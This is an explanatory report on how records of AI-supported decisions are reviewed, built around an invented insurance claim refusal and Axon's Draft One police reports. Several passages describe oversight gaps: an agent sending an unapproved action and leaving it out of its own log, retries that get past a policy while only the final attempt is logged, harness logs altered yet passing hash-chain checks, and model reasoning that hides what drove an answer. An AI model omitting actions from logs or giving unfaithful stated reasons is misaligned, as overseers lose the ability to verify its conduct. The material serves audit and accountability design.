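# Who reviews AI-supported actions, and what the review is for

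## What is a reviewable record, and who reads it?

An AI-supported action is any decision or act that an AI system made, drafted, recommended or carried out, with or without a person's approval. When an organisation takes such an action, software automatically logs what the system did and when, and people add notes, forms and approvals. Supervisors, compliance staff, engineers or a customer with a complaint may read these records weeks or years later. The process behind the action is reviewable if its records let others examine both the individual decision and the process as a whole.

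A log alone is seldom enough to make a decision reviewable. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied, to what material and within what limits. A decision record preserves this link between inputs and outcome by stating the decision, who made it, the evidence and the rule. Where the link is missing, Brandes argues, later readers infer too much from the file's label and take "accepted" to mean "true".

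### A refused claim

In an invented case, a policyholder claims £4,800 from a home insurer after water from under the dishwasher ruins the kitchen floor, and sends photographs and a two-page plumber's report. The insurer's AI assistant recommends refusing the claim under the clause that excludes gradual leaks. A claims handler opens the recommendation at 10:31 and confirms it at 10:32, and the refusal letter goes out that afternoon. The policy covers burst hoses, but the assistant never received page two of the report, where the plumber attributed the damage to a hose that had burst the day before.

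The handler's confirmation is a sign-off, meaning a named person's approval of an AI-supported action. Rejecting or changing the recommendation would have been an override.

NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a draft from the US National Council of Insurance Legislators, would let only a qualified human professional deny a claim, and only after analysing the facts independently of any algorithm. The insurer would have to record who made the decision, when and on what basis, including any information from an AI system. If the record showed that the reviewer confirmed a denial one minute after opening the claim, it would be hard to argue that they had analysed the facts independently.

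Minutes from NAIC (2026), the association of US state insurance regulators, show that a life insurers' trade body asked for algorithms that do not decide autonomously to be excluded from a tool for evaluating insurers' AI. The regulators' working group kept them in because they still influence human decisions. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) contrasts a system that prepares a claim summary for an adjuster, which remains assistive, with one that routes and pays claims. The invented assistant is formally like the first system, but whether it is assistive in practice depends on what the handler does with the minute.

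### The readers

Five kinds of reader have a regular reason to open the record of this refusal.

| Reader | Question | When | What the reader can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Did the handler have good grounds for confirming this? | Before the letter goes out, if the insurer requires a second approval; otherwise soon after | Hold or reopen the claim, talk to the handler |
| Quality reviewer | Is this refusal wrong, and are others wrong in the same way? | Weekly or monthly, on a sample of closed claims | Get the claim corrected, report the pattern |
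| Compliance or risk team | Did the insurer follow the law and its own rules, and do its controls work? | On a schedule, or after an incident | Demand a fix, restrict the assistant's use, report to senior management |
| Service owner (the person responsible for how the claims service performs from day to day) | What keeps going wrong, and where? | Continually, mostly through totals and trends | Change the workflow or the settings, ask the AI developers for a repair |
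| Claimant | Why did the insurer refuse, and how can I challenge it? | On receiving the letter | Send evidence, complain, go to an ombudsman or a court |

The staff roles correspond loosely to three layers of oversight that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes with medical examples. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer watches a model's performance drift over many tasks and eventually retrains it. In the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining in response to patient reports. All three monitor the same work and differ mainly in what they have the power to change.

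The patient in that scheme supplies reports but oversees nothing. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, include the affected person among the readers. They write that developers need detailed trajectories and exceptions, whereas an affected third party may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a route to correction. One trace rarely serves everybody, because a full one may expose sensitive data and a short summary may leave out the evidence that a challenge requires. They propose a separate view for each role, with every view tied to the same action identifier and source record. In the insurance case, a developer should be able to use the reference number on the claimant's letter to find the log entry for 10:32.

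Guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out chains of actions with little supervision) makes a similar division. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for actions that authorised parties can reconstruct, and for interfaces through which end users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. But the end user of the insurer's assistant is the handler, so an interface for end users would not help the claimant.

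External auditors and regulators also read some of this material to answer their own questions. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* describes one list of such questions, NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which gives state regulators a common way to gather evidence from insurers.

### Approval before the action, review after it

A supervisor who must approve a refusal before the letter is sent has a different job from a reviewer who reads it a month later, even if both look at the same screen. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish such roles by how the person causally affects the decision. A person is a gate if the process can't produce an effective decision without them, and a switch if they can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Anyone whose sign-off is mandatory is a gate, however routine the sign-off becomes, so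 the handler is a gate. Someone who reads logs every month can correct only the system's future behaviour, for instance by adjusting its settings.

The time between a decision and its review does not determine whether the review counts as intervention in time. If the insurer held all refusals overnight and released them after a batch check, the checker could still stop each one, and Baum and Laux would count that as intervention in time. A refusal also differs from a surgical error because the insurer can pay in May what it refused in April. On Baum and Laux's scheme, that payment is presumably a new decision, and the claimant has still gone weeks without the money.

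People can pass a gate without checking anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) makes the strong claim that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight at all. The usual suspected cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Later review can expose this bias, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the person agreed with the machine. Nobody has an obvious reason to reopen those cases.

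Agents shift the balance further towards review afterwards because, as *Data Governance* also notes, nobody can approve every action of a system that plans and acts across a long task. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 summary of early work on the subject, Chan points out that live monitoring suits behaviour that plainly breaks a rule, but some harm can be recognised only long afterwards. For example, a single claim refused for a gradual leak looks ordinary, and the problem becomes visible only when page two of a report is missing in forty refusals. Review must still happen early enough to prevent some harm. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checkpoint which appears after the payment or the message has gone "records consent too late".

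### Three purposes, one record

People read these records for assurance, organisational learning and accountability. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system and its controls work as intended. Organisational learning is a lasting change in how an organisation works that comes from examining what happened. Accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The internal purposes seem to dominate in practice. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners, of whom 74% said their organisations kept records to monitor or improve performance and 65% said they did so to verify correct operation or find faults.

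The record of the refusal contains the recommendation, the cited clause, the list of files the assistant received, and the confirmation at 10:32 under the handler's name. For assurance, the compliance team wants to know whether confirmation by a handler works as a control. They can't determine this from one record, so they have to compare it with several hundred others and look at how long handlers took, how often they overrode the assistant, and how often they should have.

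For learning, the file list is the useful item because it leads to the import step that dropped page two. The handler's name hardly matters. The insurer has learned from the error only when the import step works and stays working, not when somebody writes the error up. For accountability, the name matters a great deal, as do the clause and the reasons, because somebody has to justify this refusal to this claimant. A low error rate across all claims would be good news for the compliance team, but it wouldn't justify the refusal to the claimant.

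### Bovens's model of accountability

Much writing on accountability for algorithms uses the model in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about European public bodies. In this model, an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, must give an account that explains and justifies its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, secure redress without formal power to sanction. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information.

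By this standard, an insurer that published every log would be transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular forum would have to look at them. Shi and DiFranzo likewise argue that an agent's log may be evidence within the procedure but is not the procedure itself. They examined 63 public papers and documents on agent systems and found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37, but a way to contest an action in only one. They chose documents rich in technical detail and counted only what was public, so the figures are weak evidence of how many firms have a working complaints route, though they do suggest what builders of agents think is worth writing down.

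Bovens sorts accountability into five kinds by forum:

- political, to elected representatives, parties, voters and the media
- legal, to courts
- administrative, to inspectorates, ombudsmen and audit offices
- professional, to peers and disciplinary bodies
- social, to clients, interest groups and the wider public

A court would ask whether the policy's terms permitted the refusal. An ombudsman might ask whether the insurer treated the claimant fairly, and a professional body whether the handler met its standards. Political accountability reaches a private insurer only indirectly, through legislators who write the rules. Forums want different information, apply different criteria and may reach different verdicts on the same conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. He also doubts that social accountability always counts as accountability, since clients and interest groups often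 lack the power to judge or sanction. A claimant who has a good record of the decision but no ombudsman to take it to also lacks that power.

The converse difficulty is the problem of many hands, where several people contribute to one outcome. The handler confirmed the refusal, the service owner designed the workflow, a developer built the import step, and the insurer sent the letter. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to proceed. It can hold the organisation itself to account, let the person at the top answer for everyone, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person by what that person did. He finds the last morally the most adequate. It also requires the most detailed records, because somebody must be able to establish what each person contributed. For this reason, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a shared, time-stamped record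 of changes and approvals across a system's whole life, since several companies may have worked on the system.

Bovens also names learning as one purpose of accountability, because the prospect of sanctions pushes officials to look for better ways of working, and seeing officials held to account in public teaches others in similar positions.

### The reviewability framework

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, build on Bovens and ask what an organisation must record to give such accounts. Their model is English administrative law, under which courts reviewing an official decision generally ask whether the process was proper and lawful rather than whether the outcome was right. They borrow the view of a decision as a process that begins well before the decision is made and continues into its effects, but they do not want to hold companies to public-law standards.

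They divide that process into four stages. Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing likely impacts and procuring the system. Model building covers collecting and preparing data, training and testing. Decision-making covers deployment, use and consequences. Investigation covers audits and disclosures, which should also leave records. For the refused claim, the minute at 10:31 falls under decision-making. A reviewer might also find at commissioning that the insurer bought the assistant to clear simple cases quickly, and at model building that nobody tested it on scanned reports.

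Recording everything at every stage is no solution, in their view. It creates privacy risks and buries the reader, whether by accident or because somebody prefers it that way. Information should instead pass four tests:

- Relevant: it suits the particular relationship, meaning who owes an account to whom.
- Accurate: it is correct, complete and representative. A record that lists the plumber's report as "considered" fails if the assistant received only page one.
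- Proportionate: its level of detail matches the transparency that the relationship requires.
- Comprehensible: the people who receive it can understand it.

The same log can pass for a developer and fail for a claimant, so an insurer cannot apply the tests once and be finished.

An explanation of the model can miss the causes of a bad decision. A perfect explanation from the insurer might show that the assistant gave most weight to staining in a photograph and to the word "damp" on page one, but it would not reveal the missing page or the handler's haste. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often originate outside the model, in its purpose, in the assumptions behind its design and use, or in the organisation around it, and that technical components cannot account for what people did. Explanations also shift work onto the people affected, who must understand and contest a model they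 had little choice about. A reviewer can often do without an explanation. To check whether a decision rested on all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, it may be enough to examine the chosen factors, the training data, the inputs and the outputs. Cobbe and colleagues accept that explanations help with some tasks, such as engineering the model.

Brandes distinguishes an explanation of how a decision arose from a justification of why it holds. Under the framework, reviewers generally collate material from several stages, and record formats are left to future work. Brandes instead wants each decision to be understandable from a single record, made when the decision is issued. That is clearly better for the claimant, but a developer looking for page two will still have to collate material from several stages.

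Such a developer needs what Chappidi and colleagues call records from a system and records about it. Records from the system describe how it and its workflow ran, including the files received, the recommendation, the times and the handler's click. Records about the system describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and include its stated purpose, risk assessments, test results, procurement contracts and staff training manuals. Software can capture many of the records from the system automatically, but a person usually has to write down the reasons.

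Records about a system often describe what should happen, and Cobbe and colleagues caution that daily practice tends to differ, so it is useful to compare those records with logs of what was done. Suppose the insurer's claims manual tells handlers to read every attached document before confirming a refusal. The manual alone would reassure a compliance team, and the log alone would show a quick decision that might have been an easy one. Together, they show that the handler had one minute for the reading that was meant to be the safeguard, and that page two was not available to them.

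## What must the record contain?

The insurer's systems log the refused claim automatically. An ordinary activity log of it would look something like this:

| Time | System | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:22 | Claimant portal | Upload complete: 3 images, 1 report |
| 10:29:47 | Import service | Sent to assistant: 3 images, report p. 1 |
| 10:30:12 | AI assistant | Recommendation: refuse, clause 4.2 |
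| 10:31:05 | Claims system | Handler 117 opened recommendation |
| 10:32:03 | Claims system | Handler 117 confirmed recommendation |
| 15:40:30 | Letter service | Refusal letter sent |

The log is accurate, and an engineer could do a fair amount with it. But it doesn't show how many pages the report had, what the handler looked at in that minute, or why this leak counted as gradual. A decision record of the same refusal, compiled at the moment of confirmation, might read:

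| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence available | Three photographs; plumber's report, two pages |
| What the AI selected or summarised | Assistant version 3.1 received the photographs and page one. Its summary: staining and damp under the dishwasher, consistent with a slow leak |
| What the handler saw | The summary, one photograph and the recommendation. Did not open page one; page two was not in the claims system |
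| What the handler changed | Nothing |
| Rule applied | Clause 4.2 (gradual leaks), 2026 wording, because staining suggests that water escaped over weeks |
| Who had authority | Handler 117, who may refuse claims of up to £5,000 |
| Limits of the decision | Refuses payment for the floor on the evidence listed. Makes no finding of dishonesty. Lapses if the leak proves to have been sudden |
| Route of challenge | Send evidence about the cause to the claims team, which will reopen the claim; after that, the complaints team and the ombudsman |

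The first two rows together show that the report had two pages and the assistant received only one. A quality reviewer without the list of available evidence would see an assistant that read a report about damp and reached a sensible conclusion. If the record didn't include what the assistant received, the bad recommendation would appear to the developer to be based on the complete report, which would suggest a fault in the model rather than in the import step.

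The supervisor depends on the third row. As TechTarget points out in an article on business software, the person who makes the final call may be working from a summary, score or shortlist that the software prepared. If the record doesn't preserve what that person saw, the supervisor can only open the claim file as it stands today, which may contain documents that nobody had on screen at 10:31. The row on changes matters more to the compliance team, which can't count overrides unless the system keeps the assistant's draft separate from the handler's edits. An entry of "nothing" in that row is also useful when it appears for several hundred consecutive refusals.

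The log already has the clause number, but the record must also explain why staining makes a leak gradual, because without that explanation the claimant has nothing to argue against. Compliance staff also need the version of the policy wording, since next year's clause 4.2 may exclude something else.

A record can give good reasons for a decision without showing whether the person who made it had the authority to do so. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) distinguishes between whether outsiders can understand a government decision and whether they can identify who is responsible for it. A well-reasoned refusal would pass the first test, but the compliance team would still have a problem if the amount exceeded the £1,000 that the person was entitled to refuse. The paper also proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, evaluation,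 monitoring and versions. The entry "version 3.1" helps a developer only if there is something like this dossier to look it up in.

If the record omits the limits, the risk team may misread the outcome. An analyst who finds "refused" in a database a year later could easily count the claimant among suspected frauds. If the record omits how to challenge the decision, the claimant won't know where to send page two, and the insurer's staff will hardly notice the omission.

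The record still omits the options that the assistant considered and rejected, such as asking the claimant for more evidence. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes including them. Chernov's prototype records the applicable policies, the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them whenever software chooses how to carry out a request. These records contained the answers to all six of Chernov's audit questions, while the ordinary log of a system that admits or rejects proposed changes contained the answers to two. Chernov designed the record and chose the questions, so the perfect score isn't surprising. The ordinary log's low score is more informative, although different questions might have raised it.

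### Record sufficiency

Brandes proposes a general test of whether a decision record is good enough. For Brandes, a record is sufficient if what it states about the decision is true, and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can use it in four ways:

- explain why the decision came out as it did
- bound it, meaning work out what others may and may not rely on it for
- re-derive it from the same material and rule, or see exactly why that is impossible
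- challenge it

Ten questions follow from these four uses. Brandes argues for each question with a removal test, imagining a record that answers only the other nine and checking whether a reader has lost any of the uses.

| Question | Uses that need the answer |
|---|---|
| What did somebody assert, and who asserted it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound |
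| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| What status resulted, and where and how long does it hold? | All four |
| What does the status not establish? | Bound |
| What must stay true for the status to hold? | Bound, challenge |
| Can anyone re-derive the decision, and what can't they repeat? | Re-derive |
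| On what grounds, and where, can somebody challenge it? | Challenge |

The insurer's record covers most of these questions, but not why the claim was unsettled or whether anyone could repeat the decision. To explain honestly why the claim was unsettled, the handler would have had to write that page one did not establish how long the water had been escaping, which might have prompted them to look for the rest of the report. Other people can reapply clause 4.2 to the listed evidence, but they can't repeat the judgement the handler made in a minute.

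Brandes also uses the question of why a matter was unsettled to decide when a decision record is worth making. If nothing was unsettled, an event log is enough. This is sensible, but it works only if somebody notices the doubt. The refused claim looked settled to the assistant and apparently to the handler, so an insurer that let either of them decide whether to make a full record would have kept only the log.

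Brandes argues from administrative law that the record should be made when the decision goes out. US courts judge an agency's action by the reasons it gave at the time, and they distrust new reasons it supplies later. If the insurer wrote down its reasons only after a complaint, the claimant could not tell whether they were accurate or a rationalisation.

Brandes separates four properties of a record that people easily confuse:

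- **Conformance** is correct form. Software can check that the required fields exist, that they are not empty and that they agree with one another.
- **Adequacy** means that the answers are specific enough to use. "Refused under the policy terms" fills the field for the rule and helps nobody, and it takes a reader to see that.
- **Fidelity** is the truth of what the record says about the decision. If the record claimed that the handler had read the whole report, it could be complete and specific and still be false. Only something outside the record, such as the claims system's log of opened files, could show this.
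- **Merits** concern whether the decision was right. The refusal was wrong, because the policy covers burst hoses.

A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes may still be wrong. A true and specific record of a wrong refusal lets a reviewer who wasn't there find the mistake.

### The tests of record sufficiency

Brandes first tested how much of this a program can check. The test used three invented decisions: one about a disputed label in a dataset, one about releasing an image for an advertising campaign, and one about a change in a clinical-trial registry. Brandes wrote up each decision in a machine-readable format of the author's own and made 164 altered copies, each with one defect. A basic validator, which compares a record with the format's template, rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. In the accepted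 copies, Brandes had emptied an answer, deleted a field that the subject required, or broken a connection between fields, for instance by making the rule depend on evidence that the record didn't list.

Three further checks caught the remaining 113. This was guaranteed, because Brandes had written each check for one of these kinds of defect. Brandes notes that the validator's overall catch rate doesn't apply to real records, because it depends on how many defects of each kind Brandes chose to plant.

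The validator accepted one record in which all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were blank, although two of the further checks rejected it. The five sample records that Brandes had earlier distributed with the format passed every check, yet they all gave the same boilerplate route of challenge for subjects as different as data labels and software.

Two other records were designed to pass every check. In one, Brandes rewrote the dissenting vote on the dataset label as agreement, and nothing in the record revealed the change. The other truthfully described a mistake, in which someone applied a rule about changes made after a trial began to a change made before it. A reader who compared the rule with the dates in the record would find the error and know where to object.

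Brandes then checked which of the ten questions could be answered using a format that other people had designed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that restrict content or accounts submit a statement of reasons to a public database. The database's template covers four of the questions in full and two in part. It has no place for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could re-derive it, or how to challenge it. The last gap is less serious than it looks, because Brandes examined only the public version, and the Act requires platforms to include redress information in the statement they send to the affected user.

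To see what platforms write in practice, Brandes drew 25 real statements from 25 platforms, using a sampling rule written beforehand and amended twice when the database returned errors. All 25 statements identified who had decided and what restriction followed. Brandes had also expected most of them to explain why the item fell under the rule, but 18 had no free text explaining this, even though the template has a field for it. Under a stricter reading, the number rises to 24. Only two statements addressed any of the four questions that the template leaves out. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty", and a check for empty fields accepts that entry.

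This is early work by one person, who wrote the questions, the format, the checks and the synthetic cases. A language model coded the 25 statements and Brandes checked its grades, but no independent human coder repeated the work. Of the 25 statements, 23 came from a single day, and the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements. Nobody has yet tested the claim that matters most to the insurer's claimant, that people who read a sufficient record explain or challenge a decision better than people who read an ordinary one. Still, one false record that passes every check is enough to show that passing doesn't establish truth.

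### What to add for agents

The insurer's assistant made one recommendation and stopped. Suppose the insurer replaces it with an agent that requests missing documents, asks a contractor's agent to assess the photographs, drafts the letter and sends it once a handler approves. To be auditable, such an agent needs more than a record of the final refusal, because the mistake may lie anywhere along the chain. The log needs at least:

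- **Tool calls and their parameters.** Each time the agent uses other software, the log should keep the exact inputs and what came back. "Sent letter" is of little use without the recipient, the text and the attachments.
- **Delegated tasks.** The log should state what the insurer's agent asked the contractor's agent to do, which files and permissions it passed on, and what it received in return. If the contractor's agent got two photographs out of three, this is where a reviewer would find out.
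- **Approvals.** The log should show who approved which action, with which parameters, and when.
- **Links across organisations.** The insurer and the contractor each keep their own log, so both need a common identifier for the claim. Whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents is best placed to keep the two trails consistent.
- **Plans and sources.** Where the system exposes them, the log should keep the steps into which the agent divided the task, the plans it rejected and the retrieved documents that influenced it.

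The agent's developer has to build these functions. The insurer has to configure them for its own work and protect the resulting record, which will include claimants' addresses and bank details.

*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording agents, places its recorders at five points that an agent can't avoid if it is to act: calling a model, calling a tool, messaging another agent, delegating a task and writing to memory. Organisations could easily overlook memory writes. If the agent wrongly notes in memory that this household's leaks are gradual, the mistake will also influence the next claim, and a log of tool calls alone might not show why.

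The log should also include failed attempts. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), an auditor who sees only the final action can't tell a clean run from a retry that got around a policy. For example, if a rule blocks the first two attempts to send a letter and the third succeeds, a log of only the third attempt looks normal.

Approvals are harder to record well than they seem. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. One email goes to a press address with an attachment. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm it, but this establishes only that the agent's interface logged a confirmation under somebody's account. The firm's policy requires a permission from a separate authorisation server that names the recipient and the exact attachment. The server's log is complete for the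 period and contains no such permission, so this one email contradicts the firm's claim.

The system must also tie the confirmation at 10:32 to this letter, with these reasons, for this claimant. Otherwise, an agent could alter the letter afterwards and the record would still show a confirmation. Current draft standards don't fully cover this. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for agent identity includes the requested action among its minimum audit fields but leaves out details such as the recipient.

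### Completeness

Zhao also gives a short proof that a log written only by the party under review can't show that nothing is missing. Suppose the insurer claims that a handler approved every refusal its agent sent in April, and the agent's log lists 200 refusals, all approved. The log may be complete, or the agent may have sent a 201st refusal without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who reads nothing else must reach the same verdict in each. Neither "confirmed" nor "disproved" would be correct in both, so the reviewer can't decide.

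One authentic refusal with no matching approval disproves the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete. The claim is harder to confirm, because that takes a record that the party under review doesn't control and that would have shown any extra refusal. An example is the log of a letter service that another team runs and that every letter must pass through.

The cryptographic seals that vendors often offer can reveal later edits to a log, but they don't ensure that its entries were true when written. In a hash chain, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain if somebody independent holds a copy of the fingerprint. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated the limitation with a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and also writes its log. They altered the harness so that in 14 runs it left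 out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's verification.

A log can be incomplete even if nobody falsifies it. Dai and colleagues also ran a widely used coding harness without modifying it. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved record lacked tool calls the model had made, because the harness rejected certain replies and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In all 16 agent frameworks they inspected, only the harness wrote the record.

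Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. When researchers tested readers on clean records and copies altered in one place, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones. A human panel, voting by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. The researchers made these alterations deliberately hard to spot, so cruder tampering would presumably be caught more often.

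Comparing the record with a second log, kept outside the harness, worked far better. In one set of runs, it exposed 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Those runs used small coding tasks in a controlled environment, so an insurer with twenty old systems should expect messier results. But the insurer already has several other sources to check the record against. It could compare the number of refusal letters sent with the number of refusals recorded, and the pages that arrived through the portal with the pages that reached the assistant. The second comparison would have revealed the missing page before anyone complained. Numbering the entries on each channel, as *HANSARD* proposes, would also make a deleted entry show up as a gap, but only for actions that pass through a numbered channel.

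A record can be authentic and still cover less than its reader assumes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a web-monitoring service that stopped reading some large pages at a fixed size limit. The fingerprint of the part it had read was correct, but even if signed and witnessed, it was evidence about only the beginning of the page. The paper calls for every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excluded and why. Similarly, if the insurer sealed only page one of the plumber's report, the sealed record would be authentic but contain no evidence about the hose.

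### The model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives many reasons to be cautious about copying this text into the decision record as the reason for the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) illustrates a typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer while the written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. The hint affects the answer directly, not through the reasoning that is supposed to explain it.

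How often this happens is harder to say. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that it depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison in which models differed widely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work, including some reassuring findings that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, and other findings that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A reviewer looking at a single refusal can't tell from the text which of these happened.

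For the insurer, this means keeping the assistant's reasoning in the record but labelling it as the assistant's stated reasons, separate from the rule and the insurer's own justification. The assistant may have written that staining indicates a slow leak when an instruction to clear simple cases quickly had more influence on the result. A developer can check this by changing one input at a time, for example by deleting the word "damp", adding page two or removing the instruction, and running each version several times, since the output may vary. *Position* (2026) describes a more formal test that alters the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the model then behaves as the reasoning implies.

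## What can a supervisor check before and after signing off?

When supervisors sign off on work, they usually have the finished product and whatever records the software kept of how it was made. They rarely have time to rerun a model with one input changed. Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports, at first kept almost no record of the drafting process. It can now keep the AI's original draft, so a sergeant in 2026 can check things that a sergeant couldn't check a year earlier.

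### How Draft One writes a report

Axon, a US company that makes Tasers and body-worn cameras, sells Draft One to police agencies as a way to cut paperwork. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how it works. When an officer stops recording, the audio goes to Axon's evidence system, where software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length from roughly 200 to 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate them. A language model then turns the transcript and the officer's notes into a narrative.

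The model works only from the transcript. If a man points at a broken window and nobody mentions it, the window won't be in the draft unless the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see and to repeat what people tell them. Where the transcript lacks something the narrative needs, the draft contains a bracketed placeholder, and the officer can't submit the report until the placeholder is gone.

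Agencies can turn on further safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as one about a spy network of squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. Another requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, between 10% and 40%. Neither tests the officer's review well. Someone who skims the draft will notice the squirrels and may still miss a wrong street name. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could reach 10% by reordering a few sentences without checking any.

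At the end, the officer signs off by typing their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it matches their recollection. In Axon's records software, the report then goes to a supervisor. Officers at agencies with a different records system copy the text into that system instead. They can copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before the statement appears, so someone may have used the draft even if the log has no signature.

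### The missing drafts

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on police agencies' public records and Axon's manuals. It found that the product did not save its drafts, which disappeared once an officer pasted the text into the report and closed the window. A sergeant who later found a false statement in the report couldn't tell whether the model or the officer had introduced it, or whether the officer had edited the draft.

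Many police chiefs couldn't find out which reports AI had helped to write. The logs showed when an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but staff had to look them up one officer or one report at a time. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because each one ended with a disclosure that staff could search for. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request, an Axon representative exported the data from the company's internal records.

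EFF had asked Axon for clarification but had received no answer when it published. At an earlier roundtable about the product, Axon's product manager for generative AI had said the company did not store the original draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version of a report.

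EFF replied that a word processor holds one person's thinking, whereas a Draft One report combines text from Axon's software with text from the officer. For a supervisor, EFF is right. A sergeant learns little about the finished report from a sentence the officer typed and then deleted, but may want to check a sentence the software wrote and nobody edited. EFF's broader claim, that Axon designed the product to defeat audits, is harder to prove. EFF opposes any police use of AI to write reports, and the manager's remark shows only that Axon wanted to spare its customers from disclosing drafts. But a draft withheld from defence lawyers in this way is also unavailable to the sergeant.

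### California's SB 524

California's legislature was already considering a bill on the subject, SB 524. Public defenders sponsored it, and organisations of police chiefs and officers opposed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis written for legislators. EFF urged legislators to pass the bill, arguing that a saved first draft would make it easier for supervisors, judges and defence lawyers to see which parts of a report AI had written. The bill became law on 10 October 2025, as the history in LegiPlex's *Law enforcement agencies* shows.

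Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, an agency's policy must require every report written wholly or partly with AI to name the program and include a prominent sentence disclosing that AI was used. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify at least the person who used AI and any video or audio used to create the report.

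Some summaries of the law are wrong about which drafts an agency must keep. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's note to public agencies, says they must keep all drafts and that the audit trail must identify whoever made edits. The statute requires neither. The mistake about drafts probably comes from an early version of the bill, since a text the California Legislature published in 2025 covered all drafts created before the final report. By late June, an amended version required only the first draft. The enacted law defines this as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so an agency doesn't have to keep the versions the officer edited before the final report.

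This definition is unclear in two cases. First, an officer may generate a draft, dislike it, add some notes and generate another. The word "initial" suggests that the agency must keep the first draft, but the sergeant would need the second, because the officer started from that text. Second, Draft One can work the officer's notes into a draft, so somebody could argue that AI did not produce that draft alone. That reading would exempt many of the drafts the law was meant to preserve, and an agency would be unwise to rely on it.

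The statute also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. This presumably makes it safer for officers to correct the AI's mistakes, because a lawyer can't present them as the officer's first account of events.

### What a sergeant can compare

Axon's 2026 guide describes a feature, planned for December 2025, that stores the original draft from before the officer inserted it into the report and began editing. The feature is off by default so that no agency starts storing drafts before it has updated its policies. An agency outside California that never changes the setting keeps no drafts. Axon does not save the edited versions. Agencies can also have drafts deleted along with their source recordings, but Axon advises against this where reports must be kept longer than recordings. In California, an agency that ignored this advice could break the law when a draft is automatically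 deleted with its recording.

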